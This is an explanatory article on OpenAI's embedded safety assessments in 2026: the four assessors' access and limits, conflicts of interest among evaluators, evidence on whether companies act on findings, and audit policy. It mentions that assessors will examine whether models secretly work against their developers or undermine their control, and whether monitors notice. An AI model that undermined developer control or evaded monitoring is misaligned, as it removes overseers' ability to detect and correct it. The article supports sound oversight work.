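OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced agreements with four outside organisations. *Embedded* assessors work inside a company for weeks or months instead of testing a finished model from outside, so they can look for problems in training and internal use that tests of a public model would miss. The agreement terms below come from ITPro, Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

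| | What they will examine | What they may see | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Apollo Research** | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models, including unreleased ones; training data, test results and monitoring records | OpenAI chooses which staff they speak to and can withhold material for technical, security or commercial reasons |
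| **METR** | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second study of its monitoring is planned | Saved versions of the model, and training, test and monitoring records from that run | One run only, with less access than METR had proposed |
| **Transluce** | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment after training | Models, safety documents and researchers | OpenAI approves each in advance |
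| **Goodfire** | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to models and systems, not defined further | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish findings |

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged access like an employee's. Mother Jones and Mowshowitz conclude that these terms fall short of that, though Mowshowitz also welcomes the agreements and considers the assessors well chosen. An employee investigating a problem can usually ask a colleague on another team what happened, but Apollo's assessors may be unable to do so because OpenAI has not put that colleague on the list.

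Apollo has the most detailed published terms. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will test four claims, including that training gave models no incentive to undermine their developers' control and that models have not tried to do so during internal use. The four claims resemble the smaller claims in a safety case, and OpenAI says the assessments complement its own safety cases. Apollo could therefore act as the assigned critic that the Nimrod safety case lacked.

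OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the removal affects what readers can judge. This is better than the summer pilot, in which METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had cut, according to Reuters.

Information from conversations is harder to publish. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that someone switched off a monitor during a training run. Apollo can report this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions, but readers would not learn what information was missing. The rule reasonably guards against an engineer's mistakes, but it leaves OpenAI in control of some of the evidence against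 it.

OpenAI also has a good reason for some restrictions, because AI companies worry that assessors could carry secrets to a rival. That worry better justifies controlling what information assessors take away than choosing whom they may talk to.

### Time, money and friendship

Most outside evaluators are not embedded and have far less time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra in five business days but got only four. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator who refuses poor terms may lose the chance to test the model.

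Outside evaluators can also have financial and personal ties to AI companies. METR has acknowledged that its free use of AI products and its work with unreleased models encourage it to stay on good terms with the companies. It shares a building with some AI lab staff, and some of the people involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company employees. In September, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator, although Accenture also promotes Anthropic's products to companies. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report that Mowshowitz cites, and Goodfire reportedly declined.

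These ties don't prove that anyone softened a finding. The field has a few dozen organisations, so experts with no connection to the companies are scarce. METR has also disclosed its conflicts more fully than most.

The best evidence that such ties matter comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised experiment in which some factories were instead randomly assigned an auditor paid from a central pool, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. Under the old system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less.

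The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show whether the central fund, random selection or repeated measurement mattered most. Repeated measurement would be the hardest to copy in AI evaluation, because two evaluators may disagree about what counts as deception by a model, whereas a second inspector can put a probe in the same chimney. A central fund and random selection of assessors would be easier to copy. At present OpenAI chooses its own assessors and negotiates separate terms with each.

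### Whether companies act on the findings

An evaluation protects people only if someone acts on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a Harvard study published in November 2026, collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. Of their 1,120 findings, 179 met the study's criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of those (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly attributed to the finding.

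The share of findings that companies ignored could be anywhere from zero to 86%, because the study would not count a fix that a company made quietly or credited to its own staff. But quiet fixes are of limited use to a hospital deciding whether to buy a model, because it can't tell them apart from inaction. Governments rarely forced companies to act either. The study documented some effect on policy for 40 of 211 potentially hazardous findings, and only one involved binding action.

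The Belfer Center study recommends formal procedures for responding to findings and checking the repairs, like those in other regulated industries. In American transport, for example, the Secretary of Transportation must by law answer an NTSB safety recommendation in writing within 90 days. The Secretary can reject the recommendation but has to say so. A similar rule for AI companies would take little effort to follow and would show which of the 154 findings they had fixed, which they disputed and which they had never read.

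### A voluntary accord and a state law

In late September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The accord is voluntary, and its wording leaves much to the companies' discretion. A consultant who reads policy documents for a week and a team that tests unreleased models for four months could both claim to be an external evaluator.

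An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large AI developers to undergo audits. NPR reported in September that no law required outside evaluations, and whether SB 315 is an exception depends on whether an audit counts as an evaluation. An auditor can establish that a company followed its own safety framework without testing a model. Such an audit is still useful because it makes it harder for the company to quietly abandon its promises. But if the framework sets no numerical threshold, a company can pass the audit and release a model that its own engineers doubt.

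Legal force also doesn't guarantee that assessors will be competent or independent. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public. A company whose model has harmed someone could cite a clean audit in its defence. To prevent this, legislators would have to specify who chooses the auditor, what the auditor must be allowed to see and who must respond to the findings.
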